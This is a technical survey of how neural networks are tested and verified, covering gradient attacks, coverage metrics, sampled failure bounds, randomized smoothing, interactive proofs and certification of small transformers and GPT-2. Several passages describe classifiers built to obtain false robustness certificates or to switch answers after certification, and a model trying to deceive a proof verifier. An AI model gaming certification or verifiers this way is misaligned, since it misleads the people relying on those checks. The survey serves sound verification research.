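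"Sound" and "complete" have specific meanings here. Incorrectness logic is sound because every triple its rules prove is true. O'Hearn also proved it complete, meaning that its rules can prove every true triple if an outside procedure decides which conditions imply which others. *Mizzle* (2026) extends such reasoning to programs with several threads and is, to its authors' knowledge, the first logic of this kind for concurrency to be proved complete. These theorems guarantee that a proof of each real bug exists, but not that any tool will find it.

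### When an attack finds nothing

An attack is a tester that searches a region for a counterexample. If it returns "holds" whenever it finds none, it is complete but unsound, like the tester in the earlier example of 1,000 properties.

Szász and colleagues say that this completeness holds only if the search runs the deployed network. An attack on a 64-bit copy could find an input that makes the copy fail but not the deployed 32-bit program. The attack would then raise a false alarm about a property that the deployed network satisfies, so it would no longer be complete.

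Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input number changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard example. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, describe it as a search for the permitted change to an image that most increases the network's loss. With a scoring function h that is positive when the output is acceptable, the attack can instead try to make h as small as possible:

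1. Choose a random starting point x⁰ in the box C.
2. Compute the gradient ∇h at the current point, using the same calculation that trains networks.
3. Move every input number by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers h.
4. If a number has left its permitted range, return it to the nearest limit. This is the projection.
5. Run the network. If h is zero or negative, report a counterexample; otherwise go back to step 2 until the allotted steps run out.

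Steps 2 to 4 amount to

xᵏ⁺¹ = clip(xᵏ − α · sign(∇h(xᵏ))),

where "sign" replaces each number with −1, 0 or 1, and "clip" returns the point to the box.

For the property y > −3.9 on the two-unit network, h is y + 3.9. The attack starts from (0.5, 0.3) with steps of 0.5 and proceeds as follows.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | −2.8 |
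| 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −3.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 |

Four steps find a counterexample that 1,000 random inputs would miss slightly more than half the time.

A small change to the network can make the attack fail. Let the output be y = −a − 0.9b, where a and b are the two hidden units. The property now fails only near (2, 2). From any start where x₁ + x₂ is negative, the gradient leads to the opposite corner, where y is −3.6, and the attack stays there. Half of all random starts fail this way, but ten independent starts would all fail only about once in a thousand attempts. For a real network, nobody knows what share of starts leads to a counterexample, so adding starts makes a failed search stronger evidence that the property holds, but its reliability remains unknown. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, planted counterexamples that attacks with 1,000 starts each did not find.

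### Robustness from above and below

Attacks and verifiers together put limits on the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and robustly:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no counterexample. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, an attack fools it on 30 of those, and a verifier proves robustness on 45 of the remaining 60. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 45% and 60%.

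A weak attack makes a network look better than it is, the opposite of a weak verifier's effect. This matters when the people who propose a defence also choose the attack that tests it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. They found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", which give an attacker no useful direction to search in even though counterexamples still exist. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

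Rounding shows how a defence can have this effect. Suppose the original two-unit network first rounds its inputs to the nearest 0.1. The output is then constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point, even though the counterexample at (2, 2) still exists. An attacker can recover the path in the table by running the real network forwards but calculating the gradient as if the rounding were absent. Athalye and colleagues used this kind of substitute gradient for steps that have no useful gradient. When a defence changed the input randomly, they averaged the gradient over many of those changes.

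By 2020, researchers commonly tried to adapt their attacks to the defences they proposed, but many still did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 more published defences. Re-evaluations as recent as 2025 have found the same problem in newer defences. If a defence has a valid proof, its certified accuracy is a lower bound on its true accuracy under attack, so stronger attacks can't overturn it.

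### Measuring how thoroughly tests exercise a network

When a search finds no failures, a developer would like to know how thorough it was. Developers of ordinary software commonly measure thoroughness by code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests have run, because a line that no test has run could contain any mistake. But nearly every input to a neural network runs the same code, so a handful of inputs is enough for high coverage.

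*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output, rescaled within each layer to run from 0 to 1, exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. All 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three classifiers of handwritten digits, whereas a test set of malicious and harmless files covered 100% of the neurons in its networks. Neuron coverage thus distinguishes test sets that code coverage would treat as equal, but these figures don't establish that the difference is related to failures.

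The two-unit network shows that tests can cover every hidden neuron and still miss a failure. The input (1, 1) activates the first hidden neuron and (−1, −1) activates the second, so these two tests cover both neurons at any threshold below 1. Both tests give y = −2 and pass, although another input violates "y > −3.9".

K-multisection coverage is a finer measure that divides each neuron's range into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. With 40 sections between 0 and 4, the top section of the first unit runs from 3.9 to 4, and any input that reaches it violates the property. With ten sections, the top one starts at 3.6, and tests can cover it without finding the violation. Even a fine division would rarely be enough for a large network, because its failures usually depend on the combined values of many neurons.

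*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen successors to neuron coverage. Some count neuron outputs outside the range seen in training, some record which neurons are most active in each layer, and "surprise coverage" compares a test's pattern of neuron outputs with the patterns from training data. The paper mainly examines Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 measure that avoids thresholds by using the variance of neuron outputs and the covariance between neurons.

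Kim and colleagues show that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. To prevent this, NLC's designers update the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, the score rises from 25 to 62.5, but if 10 and −10 come first, it stays at 100. On real networks, Kim and colleagues found that the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

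### Whether coverage predicts finding faults

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether test suites with higher neuron coverage also reveal more failures. They modified PGD and another attack by adding a term that rewards spreading activity evenly across a layer's neurons, and varied the term's weight to produce test suites with different coverage. They generated 2,095 suites of 100 images for eight networks, which recognised digits, classified photographs or steered cars.

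They then correlated coverage with the attack's success rate for each of 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, using four thresholds. Only two correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Average attack success fell from 65% without the added term to 35% when the term had its highest weight. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for attacks. It is weaker evidence about coverage in general, because the added term competes with the attack's objective, so some loss of success was to be expected. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim a lack of correlation but don't call neuron coverage useless.

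In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) found that gradient attacks uncovered more failures than coverage-guided generation of test images. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed this with a larger model and higher-resolution images. But retraining a network on the failures from gradient attacks did not repair those from the coverage-guided tools. The two approaches therefore seem to find different failures, which is a reason to keep some use of the coverage-guided tools. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also describes a study that found only a weak correlation between coverage and robustness.

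*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that early experiments with coverage looked more promising because of the adversarial attacks they used. Adding adversarial examples to a test set raised both its coverage and the number of failures, but the attacks had found those failures by searching for them. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that earlier studies had found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs for natural images.

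The 2021 paper also objects to counting misclassified inputs at all. A hundred wrong answers may have one cause, such as poor handling of dark images, so a test set that reveals fewer wrong answers but more causes could be more useful to a developer. The paper therefore groups failures that appear to share a cause and counts each group as one fault.

Kim and colleagues add that a test set's coverage is different from its ability to reveal faults. A test set of rare, difficult cases may expose many failures and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. Despite the weak correlation, coverage could therefore still have a modest use in identifying neurons or patterns that no test has exercised. None of these studies gives a reason to treat a high coverage score as evidence that the untried inputs would pass.

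### Deciding whether an output is right

A tester also needs an oracle, a procedure that decides whether each output is right. People have already labelled the images in a standard test set with the right answers, but new images generated by a program have no labels, and paying people to label millions of them is rarely practical.

DeepXplore avoids the need for labels by running several similarly trained networks on the same image. If they disagree about its class, at least one must be wrong. The method can't identify which networks are wrong, and it misses every mistake that all of them share.

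Metamorphic testing compares one network's answers to related inputs. Suppose a network f steers a car from a camera image x, and a program g adds rain to the image. The road hasn't moved, so the tester can require

|f(g(x)) − f(x)| ≤ 3°

without knowing the correct angle. If the network steers 4° on the clear image and 15° on the rainy one, it fails the test. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two tools that work in this way. DeepTest applies simple transformations to images of roads, and DeepRoad uses a generative network to turn clear weather into rain or snow.

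A pass means only that the two answers agree. If the correct angle is 20° and the network steers 4° on both images, the test misses the error. A failure shows an error only if the assumed relation holds. If the artificial rain hides the edge of the road, the image may have no correct answer. The requirement relates two inputs, like the monotonicity property that VNN-LIB 2.0 can express, but a tester checks one pair at a time.

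### False alarms from invalid inputs and changed labels

Most test generators change a labelled image and keep the original label as the oracle. They count a failure whenever the network gives the changed image a different label. If the changed image shows something else, or nothing recognisable, the network does give the reported output, but that output may not be a mistake.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often five generators produce invalid inputs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter values inside a generative network, which then produces a new image. DeepJanus converts a digit to curves and moves their control points. Each tool produced 100 supposed failures on MNIST and 100 on SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs. All the tools except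 DeepJanus also produced 20 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The tools started from images of the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and from images of pizza for ImageNet.

Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people to judge the results, with two people for each image. Each person chose a class or said that the image didn't belong to the task, and Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the pair disagreed about validity. In the table, "valid" is the share of the remaining images that people recognised as belonging to the task, and "same label" is the share of valid images that still showed the original class. The last column is the product of the two, a rough estimate of each tool's precision.

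| Data | Tool | Valid | Same label | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 75% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
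| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Changed labels were a bigger problem than unrecognisable images. Sinvad's house numbers usually looked like real ones, but 91% of the valid ones no longer showed the original 5. A network that classified such an image as a 1 may well have been correct. On SVHN as a whole, only 38% of valid images kept their label.

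The figures for individual tools are less certain than the overall pattern, because the study used one starting class for each dataset and only 20 ImageNet images per tool. DeepJanus probably did poorly on SVHN partly because Riccio and Tonella reused a digit model designed for MNIST, which turned colour photographs into black-and-white outlines.

Automatic filters can remove some invalid images. Riccio and Tonella tried two, both based on networks that learn to compress and reconstruct the training images. A poor reconstruction suggests that a new image doesn't belong to the task. The filters accepted 84% of all generated images and matched human judgments 78% of the time. On MNIST, they rejected most of DeepXplore's images that people could read, apparently because the backgrounds weren't fully black. On ImageNet, they accepted every Sinvad image, including four in which both judges saw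 no real object. The filters check only whether an image belongs to the task, so they can't detect that a 5 has become a 1.

Small changes to an image are less likely to change its correct label, but they confine the search to the neighbourhood of existing images. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel-level changes more relevant to security than to ordinary use, since such corruption rarely occurs in the field without an attacker or a faulty camera. Kim and colleagues warn that testing only with adversarial examples can miss failures on ordinary inputs. A generator that makes larger changes can reach some of those inputs, but a tester who uses one should have people label a random sample of the reported failures before publishing a count. At Sinvad's estimated precision on SVHN, only about 80 of 1,000 reported failures would be real.

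## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

If a network passes tests on randomly chosen inputs, it may still fail on others, but the tester can calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. This bound can be wrong, because a network that fails often may pass every test by chance. The tester therefore replaces soundness with a weaker guarantee, choosing a small number α, such as 0.05, and calculating the bound by a method that gives a false bound with probability at most α.

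### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the failure rate, the probability that one random input violates the property. If the tester draws n inputs independently, they all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes, the tester finds the failure rate at which this result would have had probability exactly α:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

The tester then reports that the true rate is at most this value. If the true rate is higher, the report is false, but the chance of n passes was below α.

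For α = 0.05 the bound is very close to 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 samples without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1% at 95% confidence. A network that fails at that rate will fail about 100,000 times in 100 million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in 100 million uses would take about 300 million samples without a failure.

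The required number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the network or its input, so sampling works on networks far too large for a verifier. It also still gives a guarantee when some samples fail. One failure in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and two raise it to about 0.21%.

As with verifiers, some valid bounds are much looser than others. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) applies Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, to a test without failures. For 3,000 samples at 95% confidence, this gives a bound of 2.2% on the failure probability, more than 20 times the exact bound.

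The 95% describes how often the method works, not the probability that this particular network fails less than 0.1% of the time. That probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Kaur compares two candidate failure rates by how likely the result would be under each. If a tester initially considers rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely, 3,000 passes reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 18%.

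### How the assumptions fail

The derivation multiplies n probabilities, which is valid only if the samples are independent. Suppose the 3,000 inputs are video frames from ten car journeys, and the network performs the same on every frame of a journey. The test then contains ten independent samples, and the limit is 26%.

The test inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. A test on a representative sample of such images bounds the failure rate in use only if nobody uses the component anywhere else. If 1% of uses are elsewhere and half of those fail, the overall failure rate can reach 0.6%, even if the test's bound of 0.1% is correct for German public streets.

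The third assumption is that nobody repeats the test until the network passes. A network with a failure rate of 0.1% passes a test of 3,000 samples about 5% of the time. A developer who can try ten times, with new samples each time, has a 40% chance of at least one pass. One remedy is to agree on the number of attempts beforehand and divide α among them. Ten attempts at α = 0.005 keep the total risk of a false limit at 5%, but each test then needs about 5,300 samples. Each attempt must also use new inputs, because a developer could otherwise fix only the failures that the last test exposed.

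*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have already tuned a classifier's settings to pass the test. An examiner could make them commit to the settings before the test, but would still need a rule for what happens after a failed test.

### Three different claims

The following claims differ, though people often treat them as equivalent. For example, in the two-unit network from the start of this report, the property y > −3.9 fails only in two corners that make up 1/1,600 of the square of allowed inputs.

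| Claim | Is it true of this network? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No input in the square fails | No, since (2, 2) fails | A proof |
| Fewer than 0.1% of the points in the square fail | Yes, 0.0625% fail | Random samples from the square |
| Fewer than 0.1% of uses fail | It depends on which inputs occur in use | Random samples from actual use |

A tester who draws 3,000 points uniformly from the square has about a 15% chance of finding no failure. The tester would then correctly report that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, but it would be a mistake to report that the property holds.

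The second and third claims can also differ greatly. If both inputs come from sensors that can't read above 2, many real inputs may lie exactly at (2, 2). If 5% do, at least 5% of uses fail. An attacker who controls the inputs can make every use fail.

Safety engineers usually want the third claim. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines the probability of failure per demand as the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong. This total depends on the operational profile, which is the probability of each input in use. A proof of the first claim implies a failure rate of zero under any operational profile that stays inside the region, so a proof is valuable when nobody knows the profile or an attacker can change it.

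### Randomised smoothing

One method uses random samples to support the first claim, that a region contains no counterexample. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. For an input x, g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy of x, made by adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in x. To estimate g(x), one runs f on many such copies.

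Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least q, where q is more than 1/2. Then g returns A for every input within a straight-line distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

of x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The noisy copies of x form a cloud that moves with x. For a small move, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies that f assigns to each class can't change much. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the two classes, and x moves straight towards it. If a share q of the cloud is initially on the A side, the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(q) away from x, and class A keeps its majority until x reaches it. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius is valid for every f if only q is known.

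Nobody can calculate q exactly for a large network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and guess that the most common class is A.
2. Run f on a larger number of new noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count how many times it returns A.
3. Calculate a lower bound on q that is too high with probability at most α.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return class A and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

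If all n copies in the second step agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which is the zero-failure bound with any answer other than A counted as a failure. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, it is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so the radius is 3.8σ. The procedure cannot certify a larger radius with these settings, even if f returns A for every input and g is therefore robust at any distance. The maximum radius grows slowly with n, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. If only 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the radius falls to about 2.3σ.

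With α = 0.001, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, so 10,000 test images would produce up to ten false certificates on average. Setting α to one in ten million keeps the chance of any false certificate among the 10,000 to at most 0.1%, and lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

### What smoothing guarantees, and at what radius

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier f can still be fragile. Suppose f returns A everywhere except at one exact input, where it returns B. Noise almost never produces that input, so g returns A everywhere and receives the largest possible certificate. An engineer who certifies g but deploys f therefore has no guarantee.

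Each prediction from g requires running f on many noisy copies of the input and counting the answers, which adds another chance of error. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is close, and returns a class other than g's true answer with probability at most α. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker may be able to cause more abstentions inside the certified radius by making the vote nearly tied.

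The method is attractive mainly because it assumes nothing about the structure of f, so it works on networks much too large for deterministic bounds. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images with a 50-layer network. They chose the noise level separately for each radius.

| Radius | Accuracy on unmodified images | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
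| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

A radius of 1 allows one pixel value to change by all 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 values to change by 8 steps each. More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image, so accuracy falls. These early figures illustrate that trade-off but do not measure the best current classifiers. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

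### False certificates from rounded noise

The randomized smoothing theorem assumes exact normal noise, which a computer can't add. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) builds a one-input classifier that exploits this difference. The classifier subtracts a = 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns 1 only if the result exactly equals the original input. In real arithmetic it would always return 1.

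Practically every noisy copy of a passes this test, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do, because rounding leaves traces of the starting point in the last digits. With σ = 0.5, the standard procedure certified that the smoothed classifier returns 1 everywhere within a distance of 1.26 of a. But the classifier returns 0 at the input 0, which is 0.82 from a.

The same trick works on images. Voráček and Hein built a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although every image had a counterexample within distance 1. A dishonest supplier who knew the test images could use such a classifier to obtain false certificates.

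The repair rounds each noisy pixel to a fixed grid of values. The program calculates the probability of each grid value to high accuracy and uses random integers to draw the value directly, rather than adding noise and then rounding. On the example with one input, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which is correct. If the program reuses the same noise for every image, certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.82 without the repair. Errors on different images are then no longer independent, but the probability of an error on each image is still at most α.

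For ordinary networks, the repair changed certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images by at most 0.4 percentage points at any radius and noise level tested, so the original certificates were probably accurate for these networks.

The repaired method can also treat the running program, with all its rounding, as f. It therefore needs no separate proof about a real-number network, which avoids a difficulty that affects most verifiers. The program must still handle each call independently of earlier ones. Voráček and Hein mention a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards, which could pass any certification test that uses fewer than a million calls and then change its answer.

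### Soundness and completeness in interactive proofs

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s, and their definitions make soundness and completeness probabilistic from the start. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited computing time that a statement is true. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) describes such a system by two numbers, the completeness error c and the soundness error s:

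- Completeness: if a statement is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − c.
- Soundness: if a statement is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever the prover does.

A check that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s is a simple example. A prover claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C. If the matrices have 1,000 rows and columns, recalculating the product the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes three million multiplications.

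If C is correct, the results always agree, so c is 0. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry somewhere. Whatever the other numbers in r are, at most one of the two choices for the number that multiplies this entry can make the results agree in that row. The verifier therefore accepts a wrong C with probability at most 1/2. The probability that a wrong C passes 20 repetitions, each with a new list, is less than one in a million. The prover must commit to C before learning r, because otherwise it could choose a wrong C that passes.

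The probability in this check comes only from the verifier's own random choices. The soundness error applies to every pair of matrices, including those an adversary picks, so the guarantee is worst-case and requires no assumption about the distribution of inputs. A sampled failure rate, by contrast, is an average over inputs. *State of the Art Report* (2023) describes argument systems, which weaken soundness in a different way, by requiring it to hold only against provers with limited computing power.

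### A guarantee for each answer

A user can't tell from a model's average accuracy whether a particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to act as the prover. For each input, the self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to convince a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand and prove that its soundness error is small.

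Soundness means that for every input and every model, including one designed to deceive the verifier, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is at most s. A model's verifiability, β, is the share of inputs from a given distribution for which the verifier accepts the model's answer. The model is therefore correct on at least β − s of the inputs from that distribution.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, and the proof consists of the numbers 1 and −1. The verifier checks two facts:

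1. 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.
2. 53 divides both 212 and 159.

The first check shows that no common divisor can be larger than 53, because any number that divides 212 and 159 also divides 53. The second shows that 53 is a common divisor. A false answer of 51 fails the second check, while 1 passes it but cannot pass the first, since every whole-number combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The soundness error is therefore zero.

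They trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

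The first model is the most accurate, but its user can't tell which two answers in a thousand are wrong. The last model proves about 960 answers in a thousand correct. The verifier rejects the other 40, of which about 26 are correct and 14 are wrong, so rejection identifies wrong answers with a precision of about 35%. The precision is only about 3% for the second model, which proves far fewer of its correct answers.

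If a user's numbers differ from the training data, the share of a self-proving model's proofs that are accepted may fall sharply, but any accepted answer is still correct. The limit from a sampled test is not guaranteed to hold after such a change. A user can also ask again after a rejection. This is harmless when s is zero, but when s is positive, each new attempt gives a false answer another chance to be accepted.

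Interactive proofs can also support a claim about a whole model. In a protocol from *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), the verifier has at most a δ probability of accepting a learned model whose average error is more than ε above the best possible in its class. This limits how often the model is wrong but does not identify which answers are wrong.

Finding a greatest common divisor is easy, so the experiment only demonstrates the principle. In theory, the method extends to any yes/no problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. But someone must first define a correct answer exactly and write a sound verifier for it, which nobody can do for tasks such as recognising cats. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that are themselves trained networks, so nobody has to write one by hand, but the usual proof of soundness no longer applies. *Human-LLM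 Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human verifier, who may make mistakes, so the soundness error also depends on how reliably that person checks answers.

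## Judging large language models

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Almost all of these models are transformers, so the completeness argument for ReLU networks doesn't apply to them. Current language models also have billions of parameters, whereas the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition had at most 76,000.

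The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and real prompts are often much longer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logical solvers and abstract interpretation so far work only on small networks. Most defences for language models, including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantee. Memory is one practical limit, because standard programs for computing bounds keep all their matrices on a single graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) spread the matrices over several processors, using methods borrowed from the training of large models.

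### Proving how often a small transformer is right

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. They proved a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million). Unlike a robustness proof, their proof covers the whole input space, but it doesn't identify the inputs on which the model is wrong.

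Running a model on every input gives its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and each number added to the input would make 64 times as many inputs to check. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives each number a weight, and the model then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 63, 62, 62, 62, the correct answer, 63, therefore gets about 53% of the weight, and the three 62s share the other 47%. Because this margin is small, a proof also has to bound the small contributions from every other part of the network.

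One proof uses this structure to check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers, and assumes the numbers are in the worst possible order. Other proofs do less checking and rely more on the explanation of how the model works.

| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Checks that grow with the square of the vocabulary | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

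The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third guarantees much less, and some cruder variants proved an accuracy of only 0.0003%. All of these bounds are sound, since the true accuracy is never below them. They are loose because each part of the network contains small terms that nobody can explain. A proof that doesn't account for how those terms combine has to assume the most harmful combination, so the bound gets looser with each part. Gross and colleagues see this as a key obstacle to using the method on larger models.

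*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of a network, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. The method can be useful for this even if it doesn't work on large models. To provide a safety guarantee, it would have to work on them, and a one-layer model without the usual feedforward layers is far simpler than they are.

### Guarantees for GPT-2

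Researchers studying larger transformers usually return to robustness. *NLP Verification* recounts that researchers first carried interval analysis over from images to word substitutions in text classifiers, and later used zonotopes to get tighter bounds. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend zonotopes with polynomial terms and apply them to GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They let every number in every token's embedding change by up to ε and ask, among other things, whether an attention head still gives its largest weight to the same token.

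Part of their improvement comes from the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the first of three weights is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. From these bounds alone, the first two could both be 0.5, so a verifier can't prove that the first is larger. But the first and third add up to at least 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second. The first is therefore larger than the second by at least 0.2.

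The method revealed a difference between two heads in GPT-2's first layer. Earlier researchers had assigned both heads the same role, attending to a repeated name. With ε = 0.0005, one head provably kept its main target in all 60 test prompts, and the other in only 1.

For results that cover several layers, the guarantee is weaker. The method replaces the layers with a linear approximation and needs a bound on its error. Zhang and colleagues estimate that error from samples and, for GPT-2, double it. They call all their certificates sound, and attacks on 450 combinations of input and ε found no counterexample. But doubling isn't enough if the true error can be three times the sampled one, so these certificates aren't sound in the sense of a proof. A strictly valid bound is available, but on a small four-layer test network it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. Even with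 sampling, the method took about 45 minutes per case on a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and certified only 41.1% of cases, while 90.9% survived an attack.

The regions are also tiny. Values of ε between 0.001 and 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest prompt with a different token, so a region of this size contains only one prompt that a user could type. Running the model once gives its output on that prompt. The certificates are informative about how stable the internal mechanism is, but they don't cover rewordings of a question.

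Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do cover rewordings. For every token, they enclose the embeddings of its synonyms in a convex set. Their property concerns interpretable replacement networks, which imitate one layer of a language model using features that people can label. Someone who reads those labels to decide whether a request is dangerous needs the imitation to be accurate. The verifier therefore tries to prove that

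|layer(H) − replacement(H)| ≤ δ

for every number in the output and every H in the set of values that reach the layer.

Current verifiers can't carry the possible synonyms for a prompt's words through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff run reworded prompts and enclose the values they observe at each layer. If another rewording produces a value outside the enclosure, the proof doesn't cover it. Their method gives a separate guarantee for each layer, which depends on that layer's enclosure being large enough.

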